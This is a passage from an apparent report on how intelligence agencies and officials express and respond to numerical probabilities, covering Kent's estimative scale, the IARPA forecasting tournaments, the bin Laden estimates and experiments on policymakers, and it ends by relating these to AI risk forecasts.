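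Almost nobody outside the government could count Soviet missiles, so critics of the intelligence agencies' estimates had no figures of their own. But the Pentagon could not present its 1969 forecast as the only one, because Safeguard's opponents included former officials who knew the weapons and could do the calculations themselves.

Historians remember these calculations because they were wrong or caused a public dispute, so these cases cannot show how often officials act on bad figures. But they weaken the argument that a study must be sound if a government accepted it. The officers' scrutiny of the Base Study counts in its favour mainly because many of them wanted it to fail. Sinclair and Portal also examined Cherwell's figures, but their scrutiny counts for less because they already wanted the bombers.

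## Numerical probabilities in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have tried since the early 1950s to tell national leaders how likely events are. Researchers can check most of these forecasts, unlike models of nuclear war, because events such as coups and invasions soon happen or fail to happen. By 2015 a large American research programme had found ways to make such forecasts more accurate. Yet American intelligence reports hardly ever used its results, so accuracy alone evidently did not give forecasts influence.

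### Kent's scale and the poets

In March 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board responsible for the estimate, what odds this meant. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. They had all agreed to the sentence, but one had meant about 20% and another 80%.

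Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meaning of phrases that express probability. They first gave numbers to eleven expressions, but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from five numbers and chose words to fit: "almost certain" for 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%. Each number had a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points. They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds analysts could not estimate. No adjective could modify it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

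The scale's margins left no word for a chance between 12% and 20%. Kent also noticed that calling a 30% chance "improbable", a synonym for "probably not", would make it sound less important than it was. A 30% chance of an invasion, for example, is a good reason to prepare for one.

Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the scale, and others never bothered to learn it. He called his more thoughtful opponents "poets". One of them accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer conveys it. Kent accepted this and deplored it. In the same year, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. Kent gave up hope of printing his chart in every estimate and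 nagged his colleagues instead.

### The Pentagon's trial of percentages

Readers who won't learn a scale of probability terms can still understand a percentage. In January 1976, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began printing percentages beside the judgments in some of its reports, along with letters that graded the analyst's confidence in the sources. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the trial to complaints about vague language from senior readers, especially Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense.

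After the trial, DIA surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but few wanted the letters. That July the agency began putting percentages on all major judgments in one series of reports. The survey was weak evidence of demand, since five-sixths of the readers did not reply and those who liked the change had more reason to reply. The following year, researchers interviewed 97 producers and readers of intelligence, and none mentioned numerical scales as an example to follow.

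The practice continued until at least August 1977 and probably for about two more years. Marchio thinks it ended largely because its supporters left. Ellsworth left in January 1977, and DIA's director, Samuel Wilson, left seven months later. Some analysts had also worried that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. They could have addressed this by checking their calibration, but a DIA analyst recalled that the agency did not consistently track its accuracy.

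### The present American standard

The failure to assess Iraq's weapons correctly before the 2003 war revived the subject. According to the National Intelligence University, that failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require reviews of whether analysts properly expressed their uncertainty. The resulting directive of 2007 told analysts to state their confidence. Its 2015 replacement, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, added a scale much like Kent's:

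| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which describes how well supported a judgment is. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has only a 50% chance of landing heads. To avoid confusing readers, ODNI forbids analysts from stating both in the same sentence.

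This scale stops two analysts from using the same approved phrase to mean 20% and 80%. But an official who should act only if the probability is above 70% still cannot tell from the word "likely" whether to act. The problem is worse for rare disasters, because "almost no chance" covers a fivefold range. The hypothetical AI licensing scheme discussed earlier was worth its cost if the probability was above 2%, a threshold that falls inside that range. In a discussion published by the National Academies, the psychologist Barbara Mellers questioned whether a seven-point scale makes enough distinctions. She also argued that the agencies could not judge new methods without a numerical measure of accuracy.

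### The IARPA tournaments

Mellers had helped run the largest test of such a measure. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid several university teams to compete at forecasting world events. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) dates the programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation, to 2010–2015. Forecasting began in 2011, with participants giving probabilities for questions that had a deadline and a clear answer, such as whether a certain leader would lose office by the end of the year. Mellers and Philip Tetlock, also a psychologist, led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited its forecasters from the public.

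The organisers graded forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. For a question with two possible answers,

score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

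A forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%. The tournament used an older version that adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles all these figures.

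The Good Judgment Project trained forecasters to avoid common biases and to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before). Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and that teams, whose members could share what they found and criticise one another's reasoning, were 23% more accurate than individuals.

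Combining many people's forecasts helped further. Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA and later became RAND's chief executive, said in an interview (Schneider and Hauser, *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy*, 2023) that even a plain average of a large crowd's forecasts did better than a group of experts deliberating together. The project's algorithm improved on the average by giving more weight to people with good records. It also moved the result away from 50%, because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and so tends to be more cautious than the whole crowd should be. One way to do this is to square the odds, which turns a crowd forecast of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) into one of about 84% (49 to 9).

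The project called its most accurate participants "superforecasters". Tetlock and Gardner give their average score in the first year as 0.25, against 0.37 for everyone else, on the scale where always answering 50% scores 0.5. Some of this 32% advantage must have been luck, since the project picked them for their results that year. If it had all been luck, the advantage would have disappeared in later years, but Tetlock and Gardner report that it grew to more than 60% by the end of the project. This is good evidence of skill at questions that close within months, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of events decades away, for which nobody has had time to build up a record.

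### Why better accuracy did not bring routine use

From 2010 the intelligence agencies also ran the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where employees traded contracts on a classified network. In a prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If it trades at $0.60, the traders collectively put the chance at about 60%. The agencies' market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. It attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and later research found these forecasts more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports.

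One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market while it ran. None of their interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts from the tournament method in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training. No agency took permanent responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that a research agency shouldn't run a mature system, and the market's funding ran out in 2020.

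To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the platforms. They sorted the answers into five explanations, and one person could give several:

| Explanation | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career incentive to use the forecasts, or no office was responsible | 60% |
| Decision-makers were not interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
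| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were hard to use | 8% |
| People did not trust methods they could not follow | 8% |

Some analysts had reason to avoid the forecasts, because crowd forecasting gives a senior specialist's opinion no extra weight for rank, and a record of numerical forecasts shows who was wrong. One interviewee, a former analyst, had thought the market was for "people who were bored" and had no actual job. Such opinions might have changed if more people had known the platforms' track record.

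Decision-makers' lack of interest is a harder problem. One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether an event has a 20% or a 40% chance. This is true of any choice that would change only at a probability outside that range. Another interviewee thought that forecasters preferred questions with measurable answers to questions that mattered for policy. If they were right, more accurate forecasts of the same events would have changed few decisions.

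The percentages in the table are only a rough guide. They come mainly from answers to a question about how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage, so they reflect proposed remedies as much as the causes of failure. The 8% for distrust of opaque methods is probably too low. One interviewee said readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, but Samotin and colleagues discuss this under lack of interest rather than distrust. When they asked what a report should include alongside a crowd forecast, most answers concerned the method.

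Many interviewees wanted a powerful official to demand the forecasts, much as Ellsworth had at the Pentagon. Sixty percent of interviewees also favored requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. A requirement would at least remain in force after its sponsor left, whereas DIA apparently stopped using percentages after losing their sponsor.

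In a quotation that opens the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, Matheny says that improving forecast accuracy by one percentage point would be worth tens of billions of dollars, given that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions. One percent of $3 trillion is $30 billion, but the government saves that money only if a leader chooses differently because of the better forecast, and the prediction market's record gives little reason to assume that one would.

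### Later platforms

Supporters of crowd forecasting tried to correct these faults. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, drew on interviews with officials to recommend a platform in a central office such as ODNI. The platform would collect probabilities directly instead of running a market, and would give readers some context for each forecast. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, June 2022) reported that the National Intelligence Council planned to pilot a crowd platform again.

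Another platform, Foretell, started outside the intelligence agencies. It was a public forecasting site run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded at Georgetown University. Foretell became INFER, which is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Tolchard (2023), in *How INFER enhances the connection between hard science and policy*, explains that INFER's staff broke a broad concern into smaller questions that forecasters could answer. For competition in AI, they looked at academic research, skilled workers and technological innovation. They were trying to ask measurable questions that mattered to policymakers.

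Tolchard also lists successful forecasts. By 30 January 2023, INFER's crowd put the chance that Japan would join American restrictions on chip exports to China by the end of March at more than 90%, and Japan did. The crowd also gave an 89% chance that the Brothers of Italy would win the most seats in the 2022 election, which they did. Two successes chosen by the platform's own staff are weak evidence of its calibration, which depends equally on how often its 90% forecasts failed. Neither example identifies an official who acted differently because of the forecast. The RAND Forecasting Initiative now combines predictions from RAND's analysts with those of an outside community.

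Some governments have used these methods more directly. A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2017) includes a case study of how the State Department's bureau for narcotics and law enforcement used forecasting tournaments. Britain set up an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. The Economist reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. Wide participation does not necessarily bring influence, since the American market had more than three times as many forecasters and almost no effect on finished reports.

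RAND's recent advice is to fit forecasts into work that analysts already do. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends combining them with scenario planning and with red teams, groups that challenge the prevailing view. Because forecasting would add to these techniques rather than replace them, this advice should reassure specialists who fear that a crowd of forecasters will displace them. It does less to persuade policymakers who see no use for a percentage. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, comes closer to addressing that problem because it involves stakeholders as well as experts and forecasters.

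### The bin Laden estimates

In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden lived in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, to which it had followed a courier. President Barack Obama, who alone could decide how to respond, received several estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there. In March, the head of the CIA team put it as high as 95%. Most people seemed to favour about 80%, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%, and a few went as low as 30% or 40%. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion".

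In late April the CIA gave a fresh group of analysts 48 hours to look for other explanations. *The Decision in Favor of Operation Neptune Spear* (Hickok, 2014) reports that they thought bin Laden was probably connected to the compound but was not there at the time. They put the chance that he was there at between 40% and 60%. Obama heard these estimates at his last full meeting on the subject, on 28 April, and concluded that the chance was fifty-fifty. The Vice President and the Secretary of Defense advised against a raid, while the Secretary of State and the CIA's director supported it. Obama approved the raid the next morning.

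Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single figure for the purpose of choosing what to do. Suppose one urn contains 40% red marbles and another 80%, and a player wins by drawing a red one. If the player cannot tell the urns apart, the chance of winning is

½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.60

A president who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally credible should act as if the probability were 60%. He would reach 50% only by giving the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher one. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that Obama had implicitly given the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates.

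Obama's figure is easier to defend as a response to the later review, since 50% is the midpoint of the review's range. But the reviewers' task was to find alternatives to the main theory, which may have made them too doubtful. Bin Laden's presence does not settle who was right. The team leader's 95% would have earned a better Brier score (0.0025) than Obama's 50% (0.25), but one event cannot show whether a person's forecasts are well calibrated.

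The disagreement probably affected the discussion more than the decision. Obama ordered the raid at 50%, so he would presumably have ordered it at 60%, 80% or 95%. Only a figure well below 50% might have stopped him. Hickok stresses that the chance that bin Laden was there was separate from the chance that the raid would succeed if he was. If the second chance were 80%, a figure used here only for illustration, a 50% chance that he was there would give a 40% chance of getting him. Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, questioned the intelligence, but he also feared that Pakistani forces would surround the compound, a danger that more agreement about bin Laden's whereabouts would not have removed.

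Friedman and Zeckhauser think analysts should give a leader one probability and say how far new information could move it. That range helps the leader decide whether to wait. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, told Obama that the agency was learning less and less about the compound, and officials feared that the plan would leak. If the estimate was unlikely to improve, waiting would have added risk for little benefit, whatever the right probability was.

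### Forecasts and deep uncertainty

Some questions give forecasters too little evidence to work with. Kent had already faced this problem when military planners demanded to know how many missiles China would have in several years and how well they would perform. The planners threatened to ask someone who knew less if his office refused, so Kent and his colleagues supplied figures but called them planning assumptions, not estimates. They overprinted a warning in red on one set of tables in case someone separated the numbers from the caveats.

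Matheny drew a similar distinction in his interview with Schneider and Hauser. He contrasted his work at IARPA on precise probabilities for particular events with RAND's work on deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities. RAND's work aims to find a policy that does reasonably well across many possible futures. His example was when AI systems will gain various capabilities, which researchers disagree about. He suggested measures that could help on different timescales, such as safety testing, safety research and better security at laboratories. He also advised caution about releasing a system's code, because a developer cannot take it back after discovering a danger.

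This approach conflicts somewhat with decision theory as Friedman and Zeckhauser present it. They hold that a person can always put a number on a belief. To find the number, one can let the person choose between winning a prize if a certain leader falls from power and winning it if a marble drawn from an urn is red. A person who prefers the urn when 30 of its 100 marbles are red must think the leader has at most a 30% chance of falling. The person's probability is the share of red marbles at which they have no preference. This procedure reveals what someone believes, but it cannot make the belief accurate or bring two experts into agreement.

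A government needs that agreement for some measures but not others. In the earlier invented example, both forecasters could support the cheap reporting rule. For the licensing scheme, a government would have to decide which forecaster to believe, even if it never wrote down a number.

Officials may also learn more from testing a plan than from a probability. Andrew Marshall, a RAND strategist who later advised the White House and the Pentagon, pressed the intelligence agencies in 1973 to express uncertainty better and sent them a paper on numerical methods. In ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, Matheny recalls asking him which of RAND's methods had mattered most. Marshall chose war games, because they made decision-makers realise that their assumptions were unrealistic.

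## Experiments on how officials respond to numbers

The Defense Intelligence Agency printed percentages in some of its reports in the 1970s but later turned against them. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes a January 2015 memorandum in which the agency wrote that it "does not condone" using percentages to express likelihood. Critics of percentages often predict that officials will mistake a rough guess for a measurement and act too boldly on it, a prediction that researchers can test.

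### What readers take a phrase to mean

An agency that avoids percentages relies on its readers to know what each phrase officially means. The Defense Intelligence Agency's scale had 34 terms to memorise. Friedman and colleagues cite a 1990 review by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz of how people usually interpret such terms. The table compares the review's figures with the ranges that American intelligence analysts must use.

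| Phrase | Official American range | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 86% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 85% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 69% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 50% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 16% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 8% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 3% (for "almost never") |

Readers barely distinguish "almost certain" from "very likely", though the official ranges don't overlap. They misjudge "unlikely" more seriously. If an analyst correctly uses it for a 35% chance, a typical reader will take it to mean less than half that. Individual readings vary much more than these typical ones. Sherman Kent found that his colleagues' meanings for one phrase ranged from 20% to 80%.

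One remedy is to base the scale on how readers already interpret probability phrases. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) did this in two studies, reported in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. For climate science, they divided the range from 0 to 1 into four intervals and matched each with a phrase that people interpreted that way. They took a similar approach with intelligence analysts of varying experience. In both fields, people understood the new scales better than those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence. But the climate scale has only four intervals, so it is coarser than the American scale, which has seven terms.

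Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, re-analysed an experiment by Wintle and colleagues on whether readers interpret probability phrases according to official numerical scales. They replaced the original measure of agreement because they thought it was too harsh. Their results still supported the original conclusion that intelligence agencies' current methods fail to ensure that writers and readers understand these phrases the same way.

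Phrases can also give advice that the writer did not intend. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2023) note that people find words less clear than numbers, and that a phrase can imply a recommendation by emphasizing either that something could happen or that it might not. For example, "there is some chance that this model will help a terrorist" sounds like a reason to act, while "this model is unlikely to help a terrorist" sounds like a reason not to. Both phrases could describe a 15% chance, but a percentage gives less of a hint about what to do.

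### Whether percentages make officials bolder

Friedman and colleagues tested the critics' prediction in August 2015 on 407 national security officials attending two military colleges. About 62% were active-duty American lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents. Another quarter were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies, and the rest were foreign officers.

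At the National War College, 208 officials read three invented proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Each proposal came in an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. Some officials, chosen at random, saw the probabilities in words, and the others saw them as percentages. They rated their support for each proposal and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales. At Air University, 199 officials read only the neutral version of the hostage rescue. Friedman and colleagues also gave all three proposals to 1,458 members of the public recruited online.

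If the critics were right, percentages should have raised support for action. The table shows how support changed when percentages replaced words.

| Respondents | Proposal | Change in support (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| War College officials | All | −0.10, not significant |
| War College officials | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.92 |
| Air University officials | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.81 |
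| Public | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.98 |
| Public | All | −0.45 |

Percentages had no statistically significant overall effect on the War College officials (95% confidence interval roughly −0.4 to +0.2). They might have made these officials slightly more cautious or had no effect, but they are unlikely to have made them much bolder. Of the nine combinations of proposal and version tested at the War College, only one, a version of the hostage rescue, showed a significant effect. Chance alone would produce at least one such result in nine independent tests 37% of the time. But the Air University officials read the same version and responded in much the same way, so the effect on that proposal is probably real. There is much less evidence that percentages make officials more cautious in general.

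The Air University officials who saw percentages also supported delay more strongly, averaging 4.11 compared with 3.14 among those who saw words. This again contradicts the critics, who feared that an exact figure would make further inquiry seem unnecessary.

The hostage rescue scenario suggests one reason for the caution. The hostages had a 65% chance of being in the compound, and if they were there, the soldiers had an 80% chance of getting them out alive. The chance of a successful rescue was 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. If the raid failed, the captors would almost certainly kill the hostages. An official who reads that the hostages are "likely" to be there and that a rescue is "very likely" to work cannot do this multiplication, and may conclude that the mission will probably succeed. AI risk models also multiply the chances of successive steps, so percentages might correct the same mistake there.

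Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the officials thought more carefully about the risks or disliked basing a decision on numbers. Confusion is a less likely explanation, since respondents who saw percentages were, if anything, slightly more confident in their choices.

The experiment also can't show what more caution would lead officials to do about AI. Its bold choice was to launch a raid, and its cautious choice was to wait. An official considering a licensing law might see the law as the risky action and postpone it, or might see releasing an unlicensed model as the risky action and support the law.

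### When officials estimate probabilities themselves

The same War College officials also answered 35 questions about world affairs. Most were factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. Some officials had to answer in percentages, and others had to choose from seven phrases on a verbal scale. Friedman and colleagues converted both kinds of answer to a common scale, so that the finer detail of percentages would not affect the results, and then calculated Brier scores.

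Critics of numerical estimates had a better case on accuracy, since officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words. Among members of the public, the gap was 11%. The main cause was overconfidence. The average percentage was 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for the average phrase. An official who feels fairly sure may start from certainty and come down only to 95%, whereas the phrase "very likely" covers much lower probabilities.

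The size of the gap depends on what the officials meant by their phrases, which nobody can know exactly. It shrank to between 6% and 8% under two other interpretations. The lowest-scoring respondents also accounted for much of the gap. Among officials who scored better than the median, the difference between percentages and words was not significant. Professional forecasters might therefore lose little or nothing by using numbers.

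Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. Friedman also points out that most national security agencies do not systematically collect the data they would need to find and correct such biases.

These experiments provide little evidence about how officials respond to very small probabilities. The lowest phrase in the 2015 experiment, "remote", covered 0% to 14%. Both the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers and a forecast of 10% would fall in that range. The experiment therefore cannot show whether officials would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe differently from a 1% chance, and that difference often matters most in AI policy.

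### How officials revise a belief

An official who receives a forecast usually has an opinion already, so the forecast's effect depends on how much weight it gets against that opinion. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) compare people with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a belief about the size of an effect, under standard assumptions, the rule is

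new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

V₁ is the variance of the person's original belief, which measures how unsure they were, and V₂ is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study finds 4. If the two variances are equal, k is 0.5 and the new estimate is 3. If the study's variance is four times the official's, k is 0.2 and the new estimate is 2.4.

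Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people between 2017 and 2019, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level staff in ministries. The others were researchers or worked for aid agencies. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an invented programme, saw two new results, and then assigned probabilities again. Before seeing any results, the policymakers expected larger effects than the researchers did. They were also more certain, although they knew less about the programmes.

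People gave more weight to results better than they had expected. In one analysis, good news raised k by 0.17. But when Vivalt and Coville kept only answers in which k was between 0 and 1, as it should be, the difference fell by more than half and could have been due to chance. Only 55% of the answers met this condition, so the data are noisy. The evidence that people paid too little attention to confidence intervals is even weaker, since only one of three analyses found a significant result.

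Neither bias differed significantly between policymakers and researchers. But the survey included only about 84 policymakers, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Small biases can add up. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant who reads six studies of a programme. The participant ends up slightly too optimistic, expecting an effect of 4.5 percentage points when an ideal reasoner would expect 4.1. The participant is also considerably too certain, with a 95% range that is 2.2 points wide instead of the ideal reasoner's 3.2.

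The same people did respond to uncertainty when they allocated money. They divided a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. When the results for cash transfers had wide confidence intervals, the share for cash transfers fell by 8.4 percentage points and the share for research rose by 5.7 points. Raising the estimated effects by one percentage point increased the share for cash transfers by 7.1 points. An AI forecast with an honest, wide range might similarly lead officials to fund more research rather than ignore the subject.

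Vivalt and Coville also found that people paid more attention to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of an equivalent confidence interval. Reporting the sample size would therefore be useful when presenting a medical trial, but it could mislead readers of AI forecasts. A survey of 1,321 AI researchers sounds precise because of its size. The large sample makes the survey a better measure of what researchers believe, but it can't correct an error that most of them share.

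In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues gave 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, results from studies of early childhood programmes. On average, the officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn a study's result, and then moved their estimates about 37% of the way towards it. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all, and 15% moved them away from it.

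The officials gave larger studies more weight, but much less than the difference in sample size warranted. One American study had about 38 times as many participants as another. If sample size alone determined precision, its weight relative to the official's prior belief should also have been about 38 times as large, but it was only 5.4 times as large.

Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials preferred good news or results that confirmed their opinions. The two teams studied different officials and measured beliefs differently, so both findings could be correct for their own samples. Briscese and List (2024) report in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a widely used programme changed their views after a large field experiment found it ineffective. Officials can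 evidently accept an unwelcome result, at least when it comes from a direct test of the policy.

### How much the size of a number matters

An official may accept a number and still respond too little to its size. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) tested this on 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies, most of them fairly senior. Only 13% of the 1,469 people invited took part, and they were probably more interested in evidence than their colleagues.

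Each official read descriptions of six invented programmes and stated the highest cost at which each would be worth funding. Toma and Bell varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it improved the final outcome (such as health) or only an earlier step (such as clicks on an advertisement for a health group). They combined these into one measure, the number of person-years the programme improved. The best version of each programme had 1,000 times the impact of the worst.

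If officials valued only impact, they would pay 1,000 times as much for the best version. Toma and Bell found that officials had an elasticity of 0.33, meaning that the price they would pay rose in proportion to impact raised to the power of 0.33. A thousandfold increase in impact therefore raised the price about tenfold (1,000^0.33 ≈ 10). A separate sample of 500 members of the public was even less sensitive to impact.

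| Respondents | Help with the decision | Elasticity | Rise in price for 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | None | 0.21 | 4-fold |
| Officials | None | 0.33 | 10-fold |
| Officials | Cost per person shown | 0.53 | 39-fold |
| Officials | Two versions shown side by side | 0.59 | 59-fold |

An elasticity below 1 can be reasonable, since an official may have a limited budget or see some value in launching a programme whatever its size. But one of the aids was a calculator that only did arithmetic on facts the officials already had, and it raised their elasticity by 0.20. Their original answers therefore can't have reflected their preferences alone. Toma and Bell think the officials found it hard to convert several facts about a programme into a dollar value. Officials who felt more certain of their answers were also more sensitive to impact, which fits this explanation.

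Officials may not respond to a probability of disaster exactly as they respond to a programme's reach, but the consequences for AI forecasts could be large if the responses are similar. In the earlier invented example, one forecaster put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%. At an elasticity of 0.33, this 250-fold difference would change what an official was willing to spend only about sixfold. The official would spend too little if the higher forecast were right, or too much if the lower one were.

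The side-by-side comparison had the largest effect on officials, and forecasters could easily imitate it. An official who sees only a figure for AI risk has little to judge it by. A table comparing the cost and expected benefit of an AI measure with those of a pandemic measure would help, if someone can estimate the benefits.

### A trial that measured adopted policy

All of these studies recorded ratings, estimates or small allocations of money. Hjort and colleagues ran a second experiment that instead measured what governments did. The mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities attended a large convention in late 2016, and the researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on how to increase local tax revenue.

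The session was about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An experienced local instructor explained the idea, showed an example letter and presented the results of several trials. In one from Peru, a simple reminder had raised compliance by 10%, and a reminder that also said most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. The mayors could ask questions and took home a short printed summary.

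Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32% of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited used reminders. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by 10.3 percentage points, an increase of about a third.

Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, and they may have been unusually keen on new policies. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all the mayors they had invited, including those who stayed away, with all those they had not, and scaled up the difference to account for the low attendance. The invitation raised adoption by only about four percentage points. The estimated effect of attending is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

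Despite this imprecision, the trial is better evidence of influence in the strict sense than any of the military cases. The uninvited mayors in Brazil show what the others would probably have done without the session, whereas historians have to guess what the Air Force would have done without Wohlstetter's study. Finance officials and mayors reported increases of similar size, so the mayors were probably not just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear.

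However, the trial does not isolate the effect of the numbers, because the mayors also received a description of the policy, an example to copy and the implicit endorsement of their national association and well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well. They also consider whether the session only reminded mayors that tax collection mattered. If so, other tax measures should have spread too, but the session had no effect on the use of financial incentives for taxpayers.

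Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. Even so, the session probably did not change whether most of the attending mayors adopted it. If 32% would have used reminders anyway and the session persuaded another 10%, about 58% still did not use them. A forecaster who asks a legislature to pass an expensive and disputed law should expect a lower success rate.

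### From programme evaluations to AI forecasts

None of these experiments gave officials a forecast about AI, and most AI forecasts provide a different kind of evidence. The Brazilian mayors learned how well a policy works, which resembles r in the formula for the decision threshold, the share of the risk that a measure removes. AI forecasters mostly estimate p, the probability of the catastrophe. The tax studies were about a particular letter, so a mayor who believed them knew what to do next, but an official who believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe still has to find a measure that would reduce that risk.

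The mayors could also rely on past results. Several teams had tested the letters, and a municipality that adopted them could check its own revenue the following year. Nobody can run a trial of AI catastrophes. If an official acts on a forecast and no catastrophe follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the action may have worked, and the official may never find out which.

The experiments also left out most of the conflict that surrounds AI policy. Nobody at the Brazilian session presented rival studies or represented an industry that the letters would harm, whereas senators in the Safeguard dispute heard experts on both sides. Hjort and colleagues caution that officials might respond differently to research from think tanks, academics or the media than to research that a trusted partner presents. This caveat applies especially to AI companies, because an official could see a company's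 forecasts about its own products as inside knowledge, advertising or an attempt to shape the rules.

The 2024 policy exercises described earlier came closer to answering this question. But participants who expected artificial general intelligence soon may have differed in other ways, such as how much they already worried about AI, and those differences could explain their advice.

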